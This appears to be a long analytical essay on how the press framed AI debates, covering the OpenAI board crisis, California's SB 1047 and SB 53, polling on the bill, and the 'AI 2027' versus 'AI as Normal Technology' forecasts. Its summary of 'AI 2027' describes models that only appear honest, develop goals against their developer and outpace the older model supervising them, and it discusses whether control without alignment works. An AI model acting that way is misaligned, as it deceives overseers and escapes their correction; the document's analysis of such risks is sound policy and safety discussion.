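A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 gave the safety explanation new support. It drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Tech Brew concluded from it that OpenAI had systematically abandoned its safety-first mission as it grew. Sutskever and Amodei now run companies that compete with OpenAI. Even if the memos and notes are accurate, they are better evidence of how OpenAI changed over the years than of why four directors voted to fire Altman.

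### Why the first story lasted

In September 2026, AFP's guide on eNCA still described Altman as having "survived an in-house coup in 2023 led by safety-focused colleagues". This is literally defensible, because Sutskever and Toner were focused on safety and the phrase identifies who led the coup, not why. But most readers will take it as the motive. If AFP had used four more words and written "led by colleagues who accused him of lying", readers would have had a different idea of what the dispute was about.

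The safety story began with the board's silence. Crikey, an Australian news site, observed that week that without much information, analysis had "defaulted to context", meaning the existing fight between optimists and doomers. Toner later said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that the more people have to accept a firing, the more obvious its justification must be. The directors had spent weeks collecting examples but published none, so employees, investors and reporters had to come up with their own justification.

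The Nightly in Australia and the magazine Al Majalla republished The Economist's article. In South Korea, The Asia Business Daily retold it under a firmer headline than the original, *Altman Dismissal Crisis as Result of Culture War*. Retellings can easily drop The Economist's remark that the reasons were unclear.

The two-camp story was also useful to people on both sides. Lichtenberg (2023) reports in *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* that within two days of the firing, Andreessen was venting his anger at the "doomer" movement online. He saw the crisis as proof that frightened people wreck companies, while Musk could use it to show that a company had betrayed its safety mission. Both interpretations relied on the two-camp story, so neither man had much reason to correct it.

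The outcome also seemed to confirm the two-camp story, since the directors best known for caution left and Altman, known for speed, returned as chief executive. CJR quoted the analyst Benedict Evans, who wrote that the drama "came from trying to slow down AI, and instead it will accelerate it". He may have been right about the effect, but the effect is weak evidence of what the directors intended.

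Newsrooms did report the correction. Fortune (2024) quoted the finding about safety and pace on the day OpenAI released it, but in an article mainly about Altman's return to the board. "Loss of trust" also doesn't put anyone in a camp, so it is of little use to a reporter compiling a guide to the AI wars. Prospect explained the crisis as doomers against accelerationists in January 2024, before the law firm had finished its work. AFP, however, was writing two and a half years after the firm's findings came out and four months after Toner testified in court.

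## California's SB 1047

Legislators can only vote yes or no, so a bill should suit the two-camp story better than an open letter or a boardroom dispute. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047, which aimed to stop the most powerful AI models from causing catastrophes. The state Senate passed an early version in May, 32 to 1. At the end of August, after many amendments, the Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 and the Senate passed it 30 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

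### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered a model made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered one, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. The American Prospect reported that no known model had cost as much as $100 million to train.

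The bill was about "critical harms", which meant:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale by an AI model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

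The first two are mostly misuse and the third includes misalignment, so a legislator could vote for the bill out of fear of either.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, write a safety plan, publish a redacted copy of the plan and build a way to shut the model down. The developer would also have had to test the model before release, and could not have released it if it posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The shutdown rule applied only to models "controlled by a developer", so developers would not have had to shut down copies that the public had downloaded.

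The state's attorney general could have sought penalties when a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations. If that computing power cost $200 million, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. Courts could also have awarded damages. A good safety plan would have helped the developer's case but would not have guaranteed that it won.

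### Safety against innovation

*California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024), a July report for Fortune, opened with a clash between people who want regulation for safety and people who think it could stifle innovation. Wiener told Goldman the fight was like "Jets vs. Sharks", the rival gangs in *West Side Story*. Goldman wrote that "at first glance" it looked like doomers against accelerationists, but she then questioned Wiener's comparison and reported worries about vague wording and the power of large companies.

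Headlines were too short to include that. Examples are Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) and, with the opposite slant, Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*.

Silicon Republic's headline was accurate but was based on the second of OpenAI's arguments. In its letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) supported the aim of developing powerful models safely. Its first argument was that weapons and national security were federal matters. Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill".

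Opponents of the bill also appealed to safety, as in the April 2024 essay *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*. Axios observed in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* that everyone says they support AI safety, but the term means different things to different speakers.

Part of the dispute was over what the bill said, which reporters could check. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had promoted the idea that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. An earlier version of the bill did require statements under penalty of perjury, but perjury means knowingly lying, and legislators later removed the penalty. Opponents also claimed that the bill would regulate small start-ups, although its threshold was $100 million in training costs, which few start-ups can spend. Quoting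 both sides on such points is false balance, but Brookings examined only the opponents' errors.

### How near is the danger?

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), the bill's best-known academic supporters, wrote in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that catastrophic risks could emerge "within years, rather than decades". Anthropic (2024) expected that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years.

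LeCun mocked the urgency, writing that researchers should first have at least a vague idea of how to build something cleverer than a cat, and only then worry about controlling AI that outsmarts people. Andrew Ng, who had opposed the pause letter with him, called the harms hypothetical. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought the requirements were premature.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024), two Democratic members of Congress from Silicon Valley, argued that AI safety was an unsolved technical problem without agreed tests, and that a restrictive law therefore had no good evidence behind it. They also wanted lawmakers to deal with scams and fake pornography before "speculative misuse". Wiener replied that other California bills already covered such harms.

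To support their position, Lofgren and Eshoo cited testimony to Congress by Emily Bender, a critic of the AI companies who had attacked the pause letter for ignoring present harms. Many of those companies shared Lofgren and Eshoo's position.

### Motors, laptops and models

Ng objected mainly that the bill regulated a technology instead of its uses. In an essay for Time, he compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender or a guided bomb. Lawmakers regulate blenders and bombs, and nobody expects the motor's manufacturer to prevent every misuse. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued similarly that if a hacker adapts Meta's Llama 3 to write malicious code, the hacker is to blame, not Meta.

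Anthropic (2024) partly agreed with this. In a July letter, the company wrote that courts rightly don't hold a laptop's maker responsible when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack. But it argued that AI developers can in principle train a system to refuse to help, so they should have a duty to try.

This disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. The more confident people are that developers can make a model refuse, the stronger the case for holding developers responsible when it doesn't. But if views on AI simply ran from speed to caution, optimists about control should want less regulation.

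### Models that anyone can download

Some companies release open models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Anthropic's argument is weaker for these, because users can remove the training that makes a model refuse requests. Brookings reported that this took 45 minutes and less than $2.50 with the best open models of the time.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder, thought the bill would ruin open development. In an August essay for Fortune, Li (2024) objected that a "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models that might be shut down. She also thought developers could not predict every use of their work. LeCun warned in The Nation (2024) that without open models, "AI start-ups will just die".

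Li's complaint about the kill switch had some basis when she published it on August 6. A June amendment had limited the shutdown rule to altered copies that the developer controlled, but left it unclear whether the developer also had to keep control of the original model. The final amendments fixed this. Her complaint about liability still applied after those amendments, because a jury might decide that releasing a dangerous model to everyone was not reasonable care, though a jury might also decide that under existing law.

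Bengio (2024), in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, replied that he had always supported open source but did not think it good in all circumstances. He wrote that people were already using one open model to make child sexual abuse images, and that nobody could withdraw the model. He and Li disagreed about whether a future model could be too dangerous to publish. Ng, whose side headlines associated with innovation, also made a safety argument, that outside researchers need open models to find safety problems.

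### Sacramento or Washington?

OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, also opposed the bill, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed", Fortune (2024) reported. Bengio and Anthropic also thought federal rules would be better in theory, but they didn't expect Congress to act in time. The two sides therefore disagreed mostly about whether Congress would act in time, which is a separate question from how dangerous AI is.

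### Who stood where

A dash in this table means that the person or company took no clear position in the statements described here.

| | The bill | Danger near enough to regulate? | Models or uses? | Open models | California first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton and Bengio | for | yes, perhaps within years | models | not always good (Bengio) | yes |
| Musk | for | long worried about AI | – | – | – |
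| Anthropic, August | cautiously in favour | yes, perhaps in 1 to 3 years | models | – | yes, reluctantly |
| OpenAI | against | supports the bill's safety aim | models | a federal matter | no |
| Li | against | – | objects to a size threshold | the bill would devastate them | – |
| Ng | against | harms are hypothetical | uses | the bill would discourage them | – |
| LeCun | against | no | products, not research (in 2023) | start-ups depend on them | – |

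The two-camp story fits the bill's supporters better, since most of them thought catastrophe was a near and serious risk. But Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting that current methods will produce human-level AI, also defended the bill, against Li, in *Dear Fei-Fei*. The opponents had much less in common. OpenAI's chief executive had signed the statement on extinction, while LeCun thought such fears were silly.

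People's positions also changed. In June, Amodei said it was too early for this kind of regulation. On July 23, Anthropic wrote that it did "not support SB 1047 in its current form", but said it would support the bill if legislators adopted all its amendments. It wanted companies to be held responsible for catastrophes after they happened, and the state to have far less power to sue beforehand. It also wanted to drop plans for a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators adopted much of this but kept other provisions Anthropic disliked, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. On August 21, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain.

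Anthropic held the same view of the danger in both letters, but its position on the bill changed because the bill was amended. Brookings thought the amendment on lawsuits, which Anthropic had requested, made the bill much weaker. A reporter who asked only whether Anthropic supported or opposed the bill would have written that the company had changed its mind.

Musk publicly insulted Wiener in July and endorsed his bill in August. Hinton and Bengio later signed a letter backing another California bill, SB 813, as did Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation (Hinton, Bengio and colleagues). That think tank had blamed the hacker, not Meta. Dean Ball, who gave the "silent consensus" lecture in 2026, opposed SB 1047 when he was at George Mason University's Mercatus Center.

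### Six polls, from 28 to 77 percent

At least six polls asked Californians about the bill in 2024, and support ranged from 28 to 77 percent. The lowest figure comes from an August poll that the firm Bold Decision conducted and the California Chamber of Commerce promoted. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) contains the full questions. The pollsters first told respondents that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs. They then described SB 1047 as creating "a new California state regulatory agency to determine how AI models can be developed". They said that under the law small start-ups might face fines in the tens of millions for ignoring "orders from state bureaucrats". They also said some people thought "burdensome regulations like SB 1047" might drive companies out, "taking investment and jobs away from California".

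The question never mentioned safety or gave an argument for the bill. The Chamber was right that fines could reach tens of millions of dollars, but a small start-up could face them only if it had spent more than $100 million on a model. Wiener said the question described "a made-up bill no one is authoring".

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for regulation, had asked a very different question in July. Its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) described a bill that would "require that companies that develop advanced AI conduct safety tests" and make them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken "appropriate precautions". AIPI told respondents that supporters thought future models "may be used for dangerous purposes" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while opponents thought the bill would harm innovation, "needlessly create red tape" and hit small and open-source developers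 hardest. The question presented both sides, though few people would object to "safety tests" or "appropriate precautions". In the same poll, 74 percent supported safety measures to prevent hazardous capabilities, but only 53 percent supported the new division that would oversee them.

After criticism of its polls, AIPI wrote a new one with Ball. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* listed the bill's provisions for safety protocols, audits, a new state board and lawsuits by the attorney general. It presented the opponents' argument that the bill could concentrate power in a few AI companies, "particularly by harming open-source AI", before the supporters' argument about cyberattacks and biological weapons. It then asked, "Do you support or oppose this bill?"

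| Poll | Dates in 2024 | Arguments in the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July 9 | both sides | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision | August 9–12 | opponents only | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Ball | September 13–14 | both sides | 62% | 25% |

Support led opposition by 37 points in the joint poll and trailed it by 18 in Bold Decision's. Wording probably explains most of that gap, but the firms also drew different samples, and Bold Decision let people answer "neutral", as 26 percent did. A shift in opinion over time is unlikely to explain it, because in early August, days before Bold Decision's interviews, AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes* had found 65 percent for the bill and 25 percent against. The joint poll is the best of the six because an opponent of the bill helped choose its wording, and its results were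 close to AIPI's earlier ones.

Most respondents had probably never thought about SB 1047. Their support in the joint poll fell as they heard more, but supporters still led, with 54 percent siding with them after longer arguments and 48 percent after a list of prominent people on each side.

The more popular answers in the two polls about whether California should act are compatible, though they also seem to conflict. In Bold Decision's poll, 51 percent thought AI policy was best addressed at the federal level and 25 percent at the state level. In the joint poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. Someone could prefer federal policy and still want California to lead if Congress did not act, as Bengio did.

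### What the veto settled

The Associated Press's *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024) called the veto "a major blow to efforts attempting to rein in the homegrown industry". But in his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with the bill's supporters on two of the four disputes. He accepted that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", while insisting that rules be based on evidence. He also thought California might well need to act alone if Congress did not act.

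Newsom agreed with the bill's opponents that models should not be regulated by size. A threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a "false sense of security", he wrote, because small, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He wanted rules that considered whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. This is close to Ng's view, but Newsom's point about small models could also justify regulating more companies than the bill would have. He did not mention open models, the issue Li and LeCun had pressed hardest.

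These were Newsom's public reasons for the veto. Pelosi's opposition may also have mattered, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator had both hired lobbyists with ties to him.

### SB 53

Newsom asked a group led by Li to propose new guardrails (Fortune, 2024). According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Wiener's next bill, SB 53, grew out of an independent report by scholars the state had asked for guidance. The Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the final law in September 2025.

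SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. It protects employees who raise concerns and calls for a public computing cluster for researchers. It has no shutdown rule, no mandatory outside audits and no new liability for catastrophic harm. Lofgren and Eshoo, two of SB 1047's leading opponents, had praised public reporting, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster in their letter against that bill, and SB 53 kept all three.

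With SB 53, California sided with SB 1047's supporters on two disputes. It treated catastrophic risk as near enough to regulate, and it regulated developers of large models, using SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had objected to this kind of threshold a year earlier, but SB 53's duties were much lighter than SB 1047's.

SB 53 avoided the fight over liability and open models. Anthropic had warned in August 2024 that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak safety plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval, and SB 53 carries that risk.

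California had also acted before Congress, though Congress can still overrule it. In June 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, attacked a federal bill written jointly by a Republican and a Democrat. In *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026), the group said the bill would stop states from enforcing any law on the development of AI models.

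## "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Reporters often set the two most discussed AI forecasts of 2025 against each other, although neither required a vote that would divide people into two sides, as SB 1047 did. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which a company's AI systems take over its research and surpass people at every mental task by the end of 2027. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did.

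"AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" came out about two weeks apart in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor later explained in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that the timing was a coincidence, because a conference had set the release date of their paper.

### A company that automates its own research

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He and his co-authors ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote their forecast as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain.

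OpenBrain trains models that are especially good at AI research, uses them to build better models, and repeats. "AI 2027" measures the speedup with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, the part of AI progress that comes from better training methods. A multiplier of 1.5 means that the company makes as much of this progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI's help.

| Date in the scenario | What OpenBrain's best AI can do | Multiplier |
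|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | solves well-defined coding problems, fails at long tasks | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | nearly matches the best research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | outdoes the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | does most of the research | 10 |
| September 2027 | outdoes every human AI researcher | 50 |
| December 2027 | far outdoes the best person at every mental task | – |

The multiplier rises much more slowly than the number of AI workers. In March 2027 OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its coding model, which "AI 2027" equates to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times as fast, because experiments need computing power and the models are still poor at choosing which ones to run. Better algorithms also supply only about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its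 usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

In "AI 2027", the fictional company OpenBrain fails to align its models because its training rewards results and can check honesty only on narrow questions with verifiable answers. On other questions, a model that only looks honest scores as well as one that is. By September 2027, the best model has aims that conflict with the company's, and the older model that supervises it can no longer follow its reasoning. "AI 2027" has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down, and presents both as predictions, not recommendations.

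"AI 2027" also includes misuse. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, the numbers needed to run it. In July, outside testers retrain a cheaper public model on data about biological weapons and get detailed instructions that an amateur could follow.

### The year in the title

The title "AI 2027" made the forecast look firmer than it was. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but the three who gave dates each thought it would probably arrive after 2027. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, 10 percent in 2030 and 45 percent after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived does not pass 50 percent until 2030, which is the median.

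Their medians have also moved. These are the dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as top humans but faster and more cheaply:

| | April 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Eli Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Thomas Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group started writing. He added that a vague forecast is more likely to come true, but a detailed one gives people something specific to examine, even if that particular story is unlikely.

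### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument starts from the stages between a new AI method and its effects on society. Someone invents a method, a company turns it into a product, individuals start to use it, and organisations and laws then adapt. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan illustrated these stages, in order, with language models, AI code editors, people making simple apps for themselves, and extremely personalised software.

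Each stage has its own speed limit, and Narayanan and Kapoor think many of these limits come from safety. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car cannot safely learn by crashing a million times, whereas the program AlphaZero mastered chess within hours by playing against itself.

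Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, so they worry less about how fast laboratories improve it. They also consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent and focus instead on power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people gain from their tools, including AI. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests.

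"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that people will stay in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. For catastrophic risks it recommends resilience, meaning defences throughout society that limit the damage when something goes wrong. It argues that drastic measures against a superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

Unlike Kokotajlo's group, Narayanan and Kapoor gave no probabilities and no year, only "decades" and a description of the outcome they consider the median. That makes their forecast harder to prove wrong, which is a weakness. They defend the choice by saying that scenarios for 2035 or 2045 make sense only to people who already think the technology will determine the future. In September 2025 they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI began to improve itself.

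*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on the website LessWrong, challenges a different part of the argument. Its author accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. The objection is fair, because a technology quite unlike electricity could also spread as slowly as electricity did. But it does less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's account of why AI spreads slowly, which relies more on examples from hospitals, courts and cars than on the analogy with past technologies.

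### Fast, slow and cautious

The first press accounts of "AI 2027" appeared before "AI as Normal Technology" was published, so they could not pair the two. The Star's column, from the week of the scenario's release, introduced it as a detailed fictional account of what could happen. By June, Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn't magic. It's just weird* (2025) was discussing both. The magazine wrote that the scenario predicts AI agents "better than humans at virtually every task within two years", without mentioning that its authors expected this to take longer. But Prospect did not simply side with one of the two. In its subheading, the magazine objected that AI is far more "unknowable" than electricity or the internet, a criticism that could also apply to the scenario by Kokotajlo's group.

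The New Yorker contrasted the two texts, and The Economist asked what would follow if AI were just a "normal" technology. The AI 2027 team accepted much of this contrast. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's long reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, said the public saw the AI 2027 team as the "AI will be fast" people and Narayanan and Kapoor as the "AI will be slow" people, and called this not quite right but "pretty close".

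"Fast versus slow" is a fair summary of the forecasts, but readers can confuse it with the dispute between speed and caution, which is about what people want. "AI 2027" predicts that AI will move fast and warns of the danger. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI's effects will come slowly and opposes drastic restrictions. On a scale from speed to caution, the paper with the faster forecast would be at the cautious end.

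Even the forecast of slow change is easy to misread. Interest in "AI as Normal Technology" surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users were disappointed. Narayanan and Kapoor found this strange because they had never predicted that AI would stop improving. They had predicted that its effects would lag even if it improved quickly, so neither a weak product nor a breakthrough would show whether they were right. Readers who had reduced the dispute to fast versus slow were treating each new model as evidence for one side.

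### How fast is AI spreading?

The two groups also disagree about the present. Kokotajlo's group cited a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey by the American Medical Association in which about 12 percent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent a year earlier. They pointed out that a doctor who uses AI may only be using it to transcribe dictated notes.

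Narayanan and Kapoor think such figures confuse access with use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults had used AI that generates text or images, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on a given day.

The AI Futures Project replied that time spent using a technology is a poor measure of its importance, since people spend only minutes a week on Amazon. More importantly, it argued that the boldest users, not the average ones, set the pace of adoption. Its scenario depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules, know the technology better than anyone and want to use it immediately.

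This answer works for only part of the dispute. Slow adoption in hospitals is good evidence that AI will not transform medicine by 2027, but it does not show that OpenBrain would be slow to automate its own laboratory. On that question, Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that better AI designs cannot remove limits outside the AI, such as the need for real-world data. The AI Futures Project doubts that this need is fixed, because human teenagers learn to drive in a few months and a future AI might also learn from far less experience than today's systems need. The number of chatbot users cannot settle this disagreement.

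### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025, members of both groups attended a workshop at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, where they spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near term and found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who attended, drafted a text from his conversations with them. The five of them published it in Asterisk that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

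It lists eleven points of agreement. Some were easy to accept because each group is only agreeing with the other's claims about a world it does not expect. Kokotajlo's group agrees that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within ten years.

All five thought that AI might match or beat experts on every major existing benchmark (a standard test of AI ability) by 2027 or 2028, but might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet. They wanted companies to disclose their safety measures, outsiders to audit models during and after training, the law to protect whistleblowers better, and governments to employ people who understand the technology. Their audit proposal went further than SB 53, which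 Newsom had signed two months earlier.

They also agreed that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, though only Kokotajlo's group thinks it is likely, and that nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems. Kokotajlo's group added in a note that handing over important decisions might make sense one day, if developers could rigorously show that the AI was aligned or adequately controlled. A year later, Amodei had to defend himself in the press over a similar idea.

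### Where they still divide

Sorted under three of the questions that divide experts, the agreements and cruxes look like this:

| | Both groups | Kokotajlo's group | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | strong AGI probably not before 2029 | more likely than not within ten years | many jobs where people beat AI for at least 50 years |
| Alignment difficulty | unsolved, so treat every system as possibly misaligned | other controls will fail against superhuman AI | other controls can help manage the risk |
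| Misuse | defenders should use AI too | AI could help amateurs build weapons | resilience is better than keeping AI from spreading |

The disagreement about timelines rests on different ideas of what strong AGI is. Kokotajlo's group thinks of it as something a company could build in a laboratory by automating research. Narayanan and Kapoor think it depends on both the system and its surroundings, so no company could build it without years of feedback from the world. Their timeline therefore includes how fast AI spreads through the economy. Kokotajlo's group treats that speed mostly as a consequence of strong AGI, since a superintelligence could help remove the obstacles to AI's spread.

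This is also why the groups argue about whether superintelligence is a useful concept. The AI Futures Project borrowed its answer from a half-serious 2017 paper that uses the standard objections to superintelligence to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a person. Size is hard to define, since a snake is longer than a man and much thinner, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than both. This comparison addresses the complaint that intelligence has no single scale, but not Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that a very intelligent system might still have little power to get things done.

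Both groups say that alignment is unsolved and that developers need other safeguards. Kokotajlo's group thinks these safeguards work for weaker systems but expects them to fail as AI becomes superhuman. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it did not even seem particularly hard. This may be the most consequential difference between the groups, and the labels "fast" and "slow" conceal it. Someone could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy and reject their view of control. They recognise this themselves, since their arguments about labour and safety hardly overlap, and many readers have accepted only those about labour.

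Their joint text is least helpful on misuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous AI in few hands, "brittle" because it depends on a single barrier. Resilience, by contrast, spreads the defences out. In Kokotajlo's scenario, spies get past such a barrier, which illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's objection.

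None of the eleven points concerns the question at the centre of the two-camp story, whether to slow AI down.

### A chart with two axes

A year after the joint text, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) proposed replacing the single line with a two-axis chart. They did so in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and placed it on the chart. The vertical axis is how seriously someone takes AI's power to transform society. The horizontal axis is how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable AI and its effects, such as regulation, professional habits and slow organisations.

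The top left holds people who think superintelligence will remove the obstacles. The essay puts many AI company chiefs there, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI because they also think its capabilities decide everything. Amodei and Yudkowsky would share this corner, although they are far apart on a scale from speed to caution. The bottom right holds people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit them. The new lab belongs at the top right, with those who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

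In medicine, for example, someone at the top left expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases quickly, while someone at the bottom right answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow and ask whether regulators could make them faster and more efficient, such as by doing some of the testing on computers.

The chart improves on AFP's guide, which put a cautious middle between two extremes. The position in the top right corner includes a view missing from the other two, so it isn't a compromise between them. The chart also explains why people who disagree about a pause can agree on how AI works.

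But the chart's axes measure how seriously people take something, and few would admit to not taking an important matter seriously. Kokotajlo's group writes about obstacles at length, and in its scenario 200,000 tireless programmers only quadruple the speed of research. The group takes the obstacles seriously but predicts that AI will overcome them. The chart makes this disagreement about facts look as if some people have overlooked something, and it places its makers among those who have overlooked nothing.

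It also has no place for alignment difficulty or for the choice between misuse and misalignment. A union that opposes faulty scheduling software and a profession that protects its fees would both land at the bottom right, though the essay acknowledges that slowing change can give people time to shape it. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, a mostly approving response, the consultant Neely (2026) objected that organisations that redesign their rules in a hurry can break controls they later wish they had kept, but answered that doing nothing is not neutral either, because the tools arrive anyway.

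### Forecasts against the record so far

Both texts have held up imperfectly over the past twenty months. The newsletter Second Thoughts reported that Kokotajlo's group, grading its own forecast, found that overall progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, while AI's contribution to speeding up its own development was only 17 percent of what the group had predicted. At 65 percent of the pace, the superhuman programmer forecast for March 2027, 23 months after publication, would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028. The shortfall in AI's contribution matters more, since the whole scenario depends on that contribution growing.

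Some events happened earlier than in the scenario. It has the US Defense Department expanding its AI contracts in late 2026, but the department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in the summer of 2025. By September 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code.

The date "AI 2027" gives for its programming milestone still looks too early. "AI 2027" projected that if growth in the length of tasks AI can complete kept speeding up, AI could by March 2027 complete software tasks that take a skilled person years, with 80 percent reliability. METR's measurement in the spring of 2026 was 3.1 hours. To reach even one working year, about 2,000 hours, that figure would have to double more than nine times in ten or eleven months, or about once every five weeks. The fastest trend "AI 2027" cited was a doubling every four months.

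Both groups were too cautious about science. In their joint text, they expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, worked out with Claude, came a year after they wrote this. Kapoor and colleagues can partly explain this, because they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked results, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research and write papers on it, expert reviewers rejected them. If that gap closes, their account of AI's limits loses much of its support.

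Narayanan and Kapoor's position has also shifted. In September 2025 they wrote that AI researchers were nowhere close to building systems that improve themselves, and that such systems would not lead to superintelligence anyway. By November 2026 they were taking self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it the first item on their new lab's agenda.

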